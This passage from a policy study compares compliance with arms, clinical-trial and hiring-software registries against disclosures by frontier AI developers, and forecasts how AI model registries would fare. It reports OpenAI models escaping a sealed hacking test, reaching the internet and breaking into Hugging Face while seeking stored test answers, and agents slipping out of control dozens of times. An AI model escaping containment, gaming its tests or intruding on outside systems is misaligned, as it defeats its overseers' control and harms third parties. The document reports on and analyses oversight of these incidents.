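Wright and colleagues recommend collecting the audits in one place and defining a covered tool by its purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants would count however the employer used it. The city could also require a nil report from every large employer that hires there. A few employers already post similar statements, telling applicants that they use no automated tools or that they don't rely on them alone. The second statement doesn't by itself exempt an employer from the law, but the department could test it with a subpoena.

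## Disclosures by frontier AI developers so far

The developers of the most capable AI models are few and well known, whereas New York City's regulators struggle to find out which employers use hiring software. Most of these AI developers have publicly promised governments to disclose certain information, and researchers have scored how well they kept some of those promises. Compliance with the laws that followed is harder to score because developers send many of the required reports to officials in confidence.

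### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangers, share information about risks with governments, protect their models' parameters from theft, and report publicly on what their models can do.

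In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

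The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety at the leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so the scores measure disclosure more than conduct. That difference probably matters most for the weakest area, the security of model parameters, where companies averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company might reasonably keep some of its defences secret, and several of the 11 hardly develop models at all. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security indicators with public documents, so the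 others could probably have disclosed more. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

Companies were much more willing to publish information that helps them sell their models. All 16 reported their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

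The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated images and audio. It was this high partly because companies that made no such models received full marks, as when a registry counts nil reports as compliance. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

Companies could also dispute which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company slightly behind its rivals could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best one, which removed that exemption for the companies that signed then. Neither version set a deadline for reports or named anyone to check them.

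### Late and missing reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. A safety framework sets out which capabilities a developer would consider too dangerous and what it would do if a model approached them. About 12 of the 20 companies (60%) had published one by the deadline, counting a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

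Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when they made the promise, so the summit prompted at most nine. xAI said it would revise its draft framework within three months but took about six.

A count of companies with frameworks also doesn't show changes to the frameworks' content, because a company still counts after it weakens or drops a promise. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

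Developers usually describe a new model's tests and risks in a document called a model card or system card. Three releases in 2025 drew complaints because the document was late or missing.

| Model | Released | Report published | Developer's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | It was not a frontier model |
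| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google argued that its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet due, and OpenAI argued that it did not owe one for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had a fair case because GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model, but Google's was weaker because the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro. New York employers similarly argued that the hiring law did not apply to them.

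None of the three companies broke a law on model reports, because no such law was in force yet. Critics picked these cases because something was missing, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often companies report.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The method changed each time, which accounts for much of the movement.

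| Edition | Companies scored | How the team got its evidence | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven submitted reports, team searched for six | 41 | 95 |

In 2024 the companies could publish new information in their reports for the index, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, close to the figures for the years before and after. This would suggest that companies disclosed more when someone asked them to fill in a form, much as governments did when the UN sent reminders about its arms register.

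The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. It also rewrote many of its indicators and added new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Amazon two.

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Across the industry, training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

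IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and companies that do so generally scored highest. The large frontier developers, which a registry would be meant to cover, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

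### The laws and their confidential reports

Four legal regimes for frontier developers go beyond promises. The table gives their position in December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Reports sent to officials in confidence | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Training runs above 10^26 operations, large computing clusters | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Safety frameworks, model reports |
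| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notices of systemic-risk models, safety reports | Summaries of training data, any list of notified models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Safety incidents | Safety frameworks, list of developers that filed |

The executive order left the least public evidence about compliance. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers and in September 2024 proposed a rule to require quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. Because companies reported in confidence, nobody outside the government can say how many complied, or how promptly or accurately they reported.

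### California's first year

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state confidential summaries of internal risk. According to the National Law Review, frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

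The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the model's name. The state keeps both kinds of filing confidential, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and limits access to reports on internal use to staff who need them. CalMatters (2025) noted that members of the public can also report incidents, which would give officials something to compare with the companies' accounts.

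From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incident reports. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, the office has received. Even the summary won't show how many incidents went unreported.

Outsiders can at least compare a developer's published framework with what it does. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made such a comparison and alleged the first breach of SB 53, accusing OpenAI of ignoring its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the company's first to reach its "high" risk level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages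 safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report it released with the model.

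If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI broke its framework whatever the tests showed. If autonomy is also necessary, whether OpenAI complied depends on the tests, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and used substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was clear enough to rule out OpenAI's interpretation.

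The timing of the clarification weakens OpenAI's position, whoever is right about the wording. A trial sponsor loses most of the benefit of registering a primary outcome if it explains what that outcome meant in the same paper that reports the result. OpenAI could have amended the framework first, and SB 53 makes this easy. Developers have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version, so even a lawful amendment may appear after the release it affects.

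California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not confirm or deny an investigation. No court or regulator appears to have found that OpenAI or anyone else has breached SB 53, so the GPT-5.3-Codex case remains an allegation, which OpenAI denies.

### The incident the law did not cover

OpenAI did not have to report the most serious known incident of SB 53's first year to the state. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment. According to OpenAI's account, as KQED reported it, they found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after reasoning that the test answers might be stored there.

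Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the four kinds of event that SB 53 counts as critical safety incidents. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls, outside testing, in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and the models were being tested. OpenAI could therefore have reported every critical safety incident in July without filing anything about Hugging Face.

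*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. He had earlier told KQED that he still considered the law strong.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. The announcement was in effect a counterparty report. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so poor monitoring would delay a filing without making it late.

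By the time of KQED's report, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed models escaping containment. The lack of disclosures from other developers is ambiguous, like a missing hiring audit. Those developers may have had better containment, worse monitoring or less willingness to publish.

### What the attorney general could find out

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions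 and obstructed the investigation.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. California's most prominent action against a frontier developer therefore appears to rest on older statutes that apply to any business.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims yet. If the figure is right, an investigator with legal powers obtained a count that neither the company's publications nor SB 53's filing rules had produced. The count is OpenAI's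 own, so it would leave out any escape the company had missed.

A second lawsuit relies on much weaker evidence. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the unfair-competition law. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. The groups had little choice of statute because, according to the National Law Review, SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue over missing or false disclosures.

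Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study that shaped SB 53, that companies' safety claims need independent verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

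Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This was largely true in the first year. A watchdog raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint after reading public documents, and the victim of a break-in exposed the July attack. Filings may have led to some action in private, but there is no public sign of it.

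Bonta told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Singer and colleagues point out that California still has to decide how much detail frameworks must contain and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

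### Europe, New York and the federal framework

The EU's duty to notify the Commission about systemic-risk models has applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine a developer that ignored it. It can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Four months of enforcement is too short to reveal much about compliance, particularly since the notices are not public.

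The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to protection of trade secrets. A full list would let outsiders look for obvious omissions.

Many developers have also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each systemic-risk model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, so its filings could be as complete as other developers'.

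Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. This is weak evidence that signing led companies to disclose more, because the code was only months old at the time and companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign.

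New York's RAISE Act has no compliance record yet. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office, within the state's financial regulator, that must collect developers' ownership statements. These statements will be the easiest of the filings to audit because researchers will be able to compare the office's published list with the companies they know to be large. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues, and a Connecticut act signed in May protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

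Outsiders can't measure participation in the federal government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release unless they know which developers officials asked and which agreed. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a developer refused to share a model or was never asked for it.

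## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The frontier developers' record is short, so predictions about AI registries must rely largely on the older cases. The table compares all eight. The weapons declarations take two rows because only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The secrecy column is a rough judgement of what a registrant could gain by hiding something.

| Case | Registrants | Duty and deadline | Benefit tied to filing | Counterparty report | Penalty used | Value of secrecy | Reporting rate | Evidence on accuracy |
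|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN arms register | 193 states | Voluntary, 31 May | None | Yes, from the trading partner | None exists | High for missiles | 37% for 2025 | 25% of checkable export entries matched |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 118 states | Treaty, 31 May | None | Yes, if the partner is a member | None exists | High for wartime supplies | 61% for 2025 | UK left out imports for years |
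| Biological declarations | 189 states | Agreed by members, 15 April | None | No | None exists | Very high for a weapons programme | 53% for 2025 | Soviet filings hid a programme |
| Chemical declarations | Treaty members | Treaty, on joining | None | No, but inspectors visit | Suspension of rights (Syria) | Very high for a weapons programme | Syria filed four days early | Syria amended its filing 20 times |
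| Trial registration | Companies, universities | Journal rule, before enrolment | Publication | No | Rejection, easily avoided | High if the planned outcome fails | Unknown; 42% of checkable 2018 trials on time | 35% of on-time 2024 trials had a different primary outcome |
| US trial results | Thousands of sponsors | Law, 12 months | Certificate needed for drug approval | No | Letters, no fines | High for a failed drug | About 70% | Registry often shows more harms than journals |
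| European trial results | Companies, universities | Guideline, then law; 12 months | None | No | Publicity, no known fines | High for a failed drug | 50% in 2018; 93% at major UK universities in 2021 | A quarter of newer filings lacked key data |
| Algorithm registers | Employers, agencies, AI services | Law or policy, dates vary | Market access in China, funding in Britain | No | Hardly any in New York | High for a biased hiring tool | Unknown | Auditors found 17 possible problems where New York City found one |
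| Frontier AI developers | About 20 companies | Promises, then laws; dates vary | None | Rarely, from a victim | None known under the AI laws | High for security and incidents | 60% published a safety framework on time | Disputed |

The reporting rates do not form a ranking, because they count different things and were measured at different times after the reporting deadlines. Even one treaty's rates can show opposite trends. According to ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026), the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting rate for 2024 was the lowest so far, but according to Control Arms, which runs ATT Monitor, the 2024 rate was 68%, up from 63% for 2022. Both are probably right, because Control Arms seems to compare the two years at the same point, about ten months after each deadline, and late reports have since raised the rates for earlier years.

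A legal duty to report matters, but less than the raw rates suggest. Wezeman found that 61% of the treaty's members had reported their 2017 transfers by March 2019, while 25% of UN members had reported to the voluntary register. But states that join a treaty on arms transparency are already more willing to report. Of the 89 members that owed a treaty report, 54 (61%) had filed one, and 36 treaty members (40%) had filed to the register. Among roughly the same governments, then, the duty raised reporting by about 20 percentage points rather than 36.

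Most of the large improvements came when someone with influence over the registrants asked for the reports. Medical journals did this with researchers and a parliamentary committee did it with British universities, though neither the journals nor the committee could impose a fine.

### How losses add up

According to Nijs, 70 of the 115 treaty reports due on 2025 transfers (61%) had arrived by 27 August 2026. Thirty per cent of those were private, so the public can read about 49, or 43% of the reports due.

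The multiplication works because the private share is a share of the reports that arrived. The on-time rate of 41% is a share of the reports due, so multiplying by it as well would count the missing reports twice. Of the 70 reports that arrived, about 47 were on time and about 49 were public, so between 26 (47 + 49 − 70) and 47 were both. That is between 23% and 41% of the reports due. For 2024, ATT Monitor put the share at a third.

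A public report can still be too vague to use. For 2024, Control Arms found that 68% of members had reported but only 23% had given enough detail to be "meaningfully transparent". Since 31% of the reports were private, about 47% of those due were public. Roughly half of the public reports therefore met the standard. If the same share holds for 2025, about 24 of the 49 public reports are useful, or 21% of the 115 due. Applying the 2024 share to 2025 is reasonable because the treaty, the unit and the standard are the same in both years.

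Officials of other member states can open all 70 private reports, so whether private filing counts as a loss depends on the reader. According to the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025), it makes it harder to spot dangerous build-ups of arms, see which governments need help, and tell how governments interpret the treaty.

In the UN register, 25% of the checkable export entries for 2017 matched an importer's entry. Multiplying this by the 43% would give a meaningless estimate that the public gets accurate information in about 11% of cases, because the 43% refers to reports and the 25% to entries, and a report may contain one entry or fifty. Wezeman could also check only about a third of the relevant export entries, and a mismatch doesn't make an entry false.

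The match rate also depends on whether it is calculated from importers' or exporters' entries. Importers declared 21 battle tanks for 2017, and 20 of them matched an exporter's entry. Exporters declared 191, of which the same 20 matched.

The treaty's match rate would have to be calculated from its own reports, not taken from the register. The treaty lets governments report authorised sales instead of deliveries, and values instead of numbers, so two accurate treaty reports may disagree more often than two accurate register entries.

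### Incapacity, vague rules and habit

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Violations more often happen because the text is vague, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. They conceded that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply, but adopted it as a working assumption. They reasoned in part that officials have no time to reconsider every obligation, so once a rule exists they follow it, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade the others.

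Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Because the protocol could not function without the data, its members and secretariat worked hard to get it, with some success. Under other treaties, governments tend to treat a missing report as a "technical" lapse.

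This account fits the Arms Trade Treaty well. Most of the states that have never reported are very poor or very small. Habit also helps explain why most governments that start reporting continue, although nobody would punish them for stopping. At the August 2026 conference, the EU proposed remedies consistent with this account, including technical assistance, political outreach and an informal group in which countries could discuss their problems confidentially, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026).

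Vague rules explain more of the compliance record in New York, where employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar case from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence despite a treaty restricting such systems. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against intricate, secret internal rules and found that it complied. Chayes and Chayes doubted that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. OpenAI's interpretation of its own safety framework is similar, except that the framework was public and a watchdog could dispute the interpretation.

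A lack of capacity can't explain the errors of rich governments. SIPRI (2015) found that the United States had left out five patrol aircraft delivered to India in 2014, although it reported the missiles supplied for them. Britain omitted a frigate delivered to Oman that year and two more from the year before. SIPRI said the large exporters certainly had the resources to report properly.

### Easy duties and weak penalties

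Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only mean that governments sign easy treaties. They imagined a school board member who cuts the orchestras' rehearsal time, hears few wrong notes at their concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

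Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) called a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argued that deeper treaties need heavier penalties. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut them by 5% holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty.

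Most reporting duties are shallow in this sense, but parts of them are not. Governments that readily list tanks withhold missile numbers. AI companies publish much more about what their models can do than about how they protect model parameters. Syria had the deepest duty, because it had to reveal an arsenal that its government still wanted to use. Suspending some of its treaty rights was far too weak a penalty.

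Downs and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, as a case in which rich rivals misdescribed their own weapons. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

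The argument made by Downs and colleagues fits the Arms Trade Treaty less well, because they were writing about treaties that a state can gain by breaking. Nearly four in ten of the treaty's reports are missing, although filing one takes little effort and many of the missing ones would reveal nothing sensitive. A government gains almost nothing by forgetting to file, so the temptation to cheat can't be the main reason reports are missing.

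### When filing pays

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a party reports its own violation if *r* ≤ *p* × *s*, where *r* is the penalty for those who report, *p* is the chance that the authority examines someone who stays silent, and *s* is the penalty if it does. For most registries, *r* consists of staff time, lost secrecy and perhaps embarrassment.

Because *p* and *s* multiply, a registry needs both. New York City could fine employers under its hiring law but hardly looked for employers that disclosed nothing. The EU Trials Tracker exposed missing results in every country, but British universities, which also faced a parliamentary hearing, reported far more of their results than French or Spanish ones.

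The inequality predicts overall compliance rates poorly. Without FDA fines, *p* × *s* is close to zero for drug sponsors, yet about 70% of the covered trials have results. The habit of following rules that Chayes and Chayes describe explains the overall rates better.

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, the authority spends its effort on people who have admitted nothing. A registry following this model would first check nil reports and registrants that filed nothing. New York did the reverse, reviewing 32 companies that had already published their audits.

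Across the eight cases, whether registrants file a form depends mostly on capacity and habit, while what they leave out of it depends on secrecy and penalties. The New York audits are an exception because the form contains little except the sensitive number, so an employer that wants to hide a poor result has to withhold the whole report.

### What carries over to AI developers

The average reporting rate for 193 states, or for thousands of trial sponsors, is a poor guide to how about 20 AI companies, most of them rich, will behave. Large arms exporters and large drug companies are closer comparisons, and both groups have had high reporting rates. Holtom and colleagues write that the arms instruments would be almost worthless without the largest exporters.

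Drug companies need a regulator's approval for their next product, whereas California's law lets AI developers release a model without approval. An exporter's buyer may report a sale, but a developer that trains a model on its own computers has no counterparty to the training. A developer that rents computers does have a supplier that knows how much computing it used.

Of the explanations for poor compliance, incapacity applies least well to AI developers. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford someone to fill in a form, although California's duty to report safety incidents also covers smaller developers. Vague rules are the most applicable explanation, because AI developers, like New York employers, are the first to decide whether a duty applies to them. The Washington Naval Treaty may be the closest parallel for what AI developers omit, since it involved a few capable rivals,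 each with a reason to understate its strength and little fear of detection.

With so few registrants, a high reporting rate can also hide a serious gap. If 19 of 20 developers filed, the rate would be 95%, higher than any arms register has achieved, but the missing developer might have the most capable model. The UN register has the same weakness, as the American withdrawal showed.

A registry of released models would miss those that a developer uses only internally, much as the arms reports miss the licence-built weapons that UNIDIR described. Reporting delays are also a bigger problem for AI. A government doesn't have to report a tank delivered in January until 31 May of the following year, almost 17 months later. The tank will still be in service then, but a developer might have replaced its model.

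### If states were the registrants

An AI treaty under which governments filed the reports would resemble the arms cases more closely, because nobody could easily fine a government that didn't file. Chayes and Chayes add that when a treaty aims to regulate private companies, each state first has to build a working domestic system. Errors would then enter both when developers report to governments and when governments report to the treaty's registry. If developers told their governments about 80% of their models, and governments passed on 80% of those, the registry would contain 64% of the models.

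Downs and colleagues' theory implies that the treaty's content would matter a great deal. Governments might comply with a shallow requirement, such as reporting training runs that companies already announce, even without penalties. Under a deep requirement, such as a limit on the size of those runs, a false report could conceal a real advantage.

States sometimes keep a treaty alive despite a known breach. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar station at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where its missile-defence treaty with the United States did not allow one. American officials protested for years but never seriously pursued withdrawal, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the station. The Americans knew about the radar because it was large enough for satellites to photograph, whereas a satellite photograph of a data centre would not show the training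 run inside it.

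## What the record predicts for registries of frontier models and training runs

Most proposals for AI registries start with released models, which outsiders can see. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield helped write the two most detailed proposals. Her 2023 Carnegie commentary outlined the idea in a few pages, and the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues added fields, deadlines and penalties. Neither proposal would record a training run before it starts, so a registry of runs needs its own design and forecasts.

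### Two designs for a model registry

Hadfield and colleagues would require developers to describe, in confidence, any model near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would not have to hand over the model or its training data. Most of the pressure to register would come from a ban on deploying unregistered models or using their services, so a hospital or bank would ask for proof of registration before buying. A developer that filed a deceptive or inadequate description would at least lose its registration, which would make the model illegal to use.

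McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register each model before its public release. Developers would report the number of parameters, training computation, amount and type of training data, general architecture (how the model's parts fit together), hardware, security, test results and monitoring after release. Parameters and computation would have to be accurate to within 10%, and the amount of data to within 5%. Developers would confirm or update every entry twice a year, because McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly updates would be too burdensome and yearly updates would leave entries out of date. Only officials could read the filings, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered.

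McKernon and colleagues kept the ban's logic and specified who would be fined. Companies that use frontier models would have to check the registry and could be fined if they didn't, much as American employers must check that their staff are allowed to work in the country. Developers that failed to register would face fines linked to turnover.

They chose the moment of release because a developer can't reliably describe a half-built model and many models are never released. They accepted that a model could do harm earlier, for instance by escaping control during a test, and thought governments should eventually look at development too.

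### Forecasts for released models

These forecasts assume a national law along these lines, with the results counted two years after it takes effect. The percentages are judgements based on the older registries.

| Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Known large developers register at least 90% of the models they release above the threshold | 85% | An audit finds a lower rate |
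| The on-time rate for twice-yearly updates is at least 20 points below the rate for first filings | 65% | The gap is smaller |
| Outside experts judge at least a third of architecture and security entries too vague to tell the model from similar ones | 75% | They judge fewer than a third too vague |
| Most disputes over scope concern modified versions of existing models | 70% | Most concern wholly new models |
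| No authority removes a widely used model from the registry | 90% | One does |

The participation forecast is based on who would be registering. The largest drug companies reported nearly all their due trial results in Europe without being fined. Frontier developers are also well staffed, and under these designs they would have to register to sell to businesses.

Developers that give their models away are the most likely to be missing from a registry. McKernon and colleagues point out that nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it. They expected the buyer's check to work mainly between businesses, since prosecuting every individual user would waste public money.

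Buyers would also have trouble interpreting a missing entry, because the developer may have broken the law or the model may fall below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to resolve this uncertainty by giving customers a contractual guarantee. The developer would still decide whether the rules apply, but a large customer could at least sue over a false guarantee.

Developers will probably neglect updates, because they need the first filing to sell a model and gain nothing from later ones. Entries are also likely to be vague, since a developer gets the same registration number for a vague form as for a precise one. McKernon and colleagues want enough detail about architecture for an expert to distinguish the model from others that perform differently, but they concede that officials will struggle to verify such descriptions. That gives developers another reason to keep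 them general. Merck's early trial entries were similarly vague.

Removal from the registry is too severe a penalty to use often. It would hurt every business that had built a product on the model, and the FDA has been unwilling even to fine sponsors that miss trial reporting deadlines.

### Models below the threshold

If 10^26 operations were the only test for inclusion, a registry would contain fewer than half of the Claude models released in 2026 even with full compliance, going by the figure Kaplan disclosed. Some of the missing models would be ones that advanced the frontier.

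Outsiders can only guess which ones. In a LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, another user guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were above 10^26 and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below.

McKernon and colleagues, who also proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations, expected it to need regular changes. They cited estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, it would have halved at least three times between September 2024, when they published, and December 2026, so a model that took 10^26 operations then would take roughly 10^25 now.

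McCandlish said the lower threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic recommends might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家. He also said the Hugging Face break-in fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold, although California's exemption for incidents during testing would probably have excluded it anyway.

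David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower figure, which he said was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Anthropic's disclosure weakens that comparison, because most of the company's 2026 models used less than a tenth of 10^27 operations.

A registry could also use criteria other than computation. Under McKernon and colleagues' design, a model would qualify if its developer trained it on 10^14 tokens (small pieces of text or other data) or if it used 10^12 parameters at a time. It would also qualify at only 10^23 operations if someone had shown that it made cyber-attacks or biological weapons easier. This last rule would probably cover many of the models that a 10^26-operation threshold leaves out. But developers run most of the relevant tests,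 so a company could avoid having to register by not looking for dangerous abilities.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use it to set common limits. Kaplan called it an excellent research tool but noted that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve science problems. A developer could therefore keep a model within a loss limit during pretraining and then make it far more capable through reinforcement learning.

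### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's December charts include three models it had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its own unreleased November model.

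Under McKernon and colleagues' rule, neither company would have had to register any of the four models. Hadfield and colleagues' plan might have covered them, since it would require developers to register large models in general, but it sets no deadline. The public learned of these models because the companies chose to publish charts.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use internal models to write training code, produce training data and test other models, so a flawed or compromised one could damage later models. The paper defines internal models by what developers use them for, not by who has access, so a model on public sale would count if the company also used it on its own training systems.

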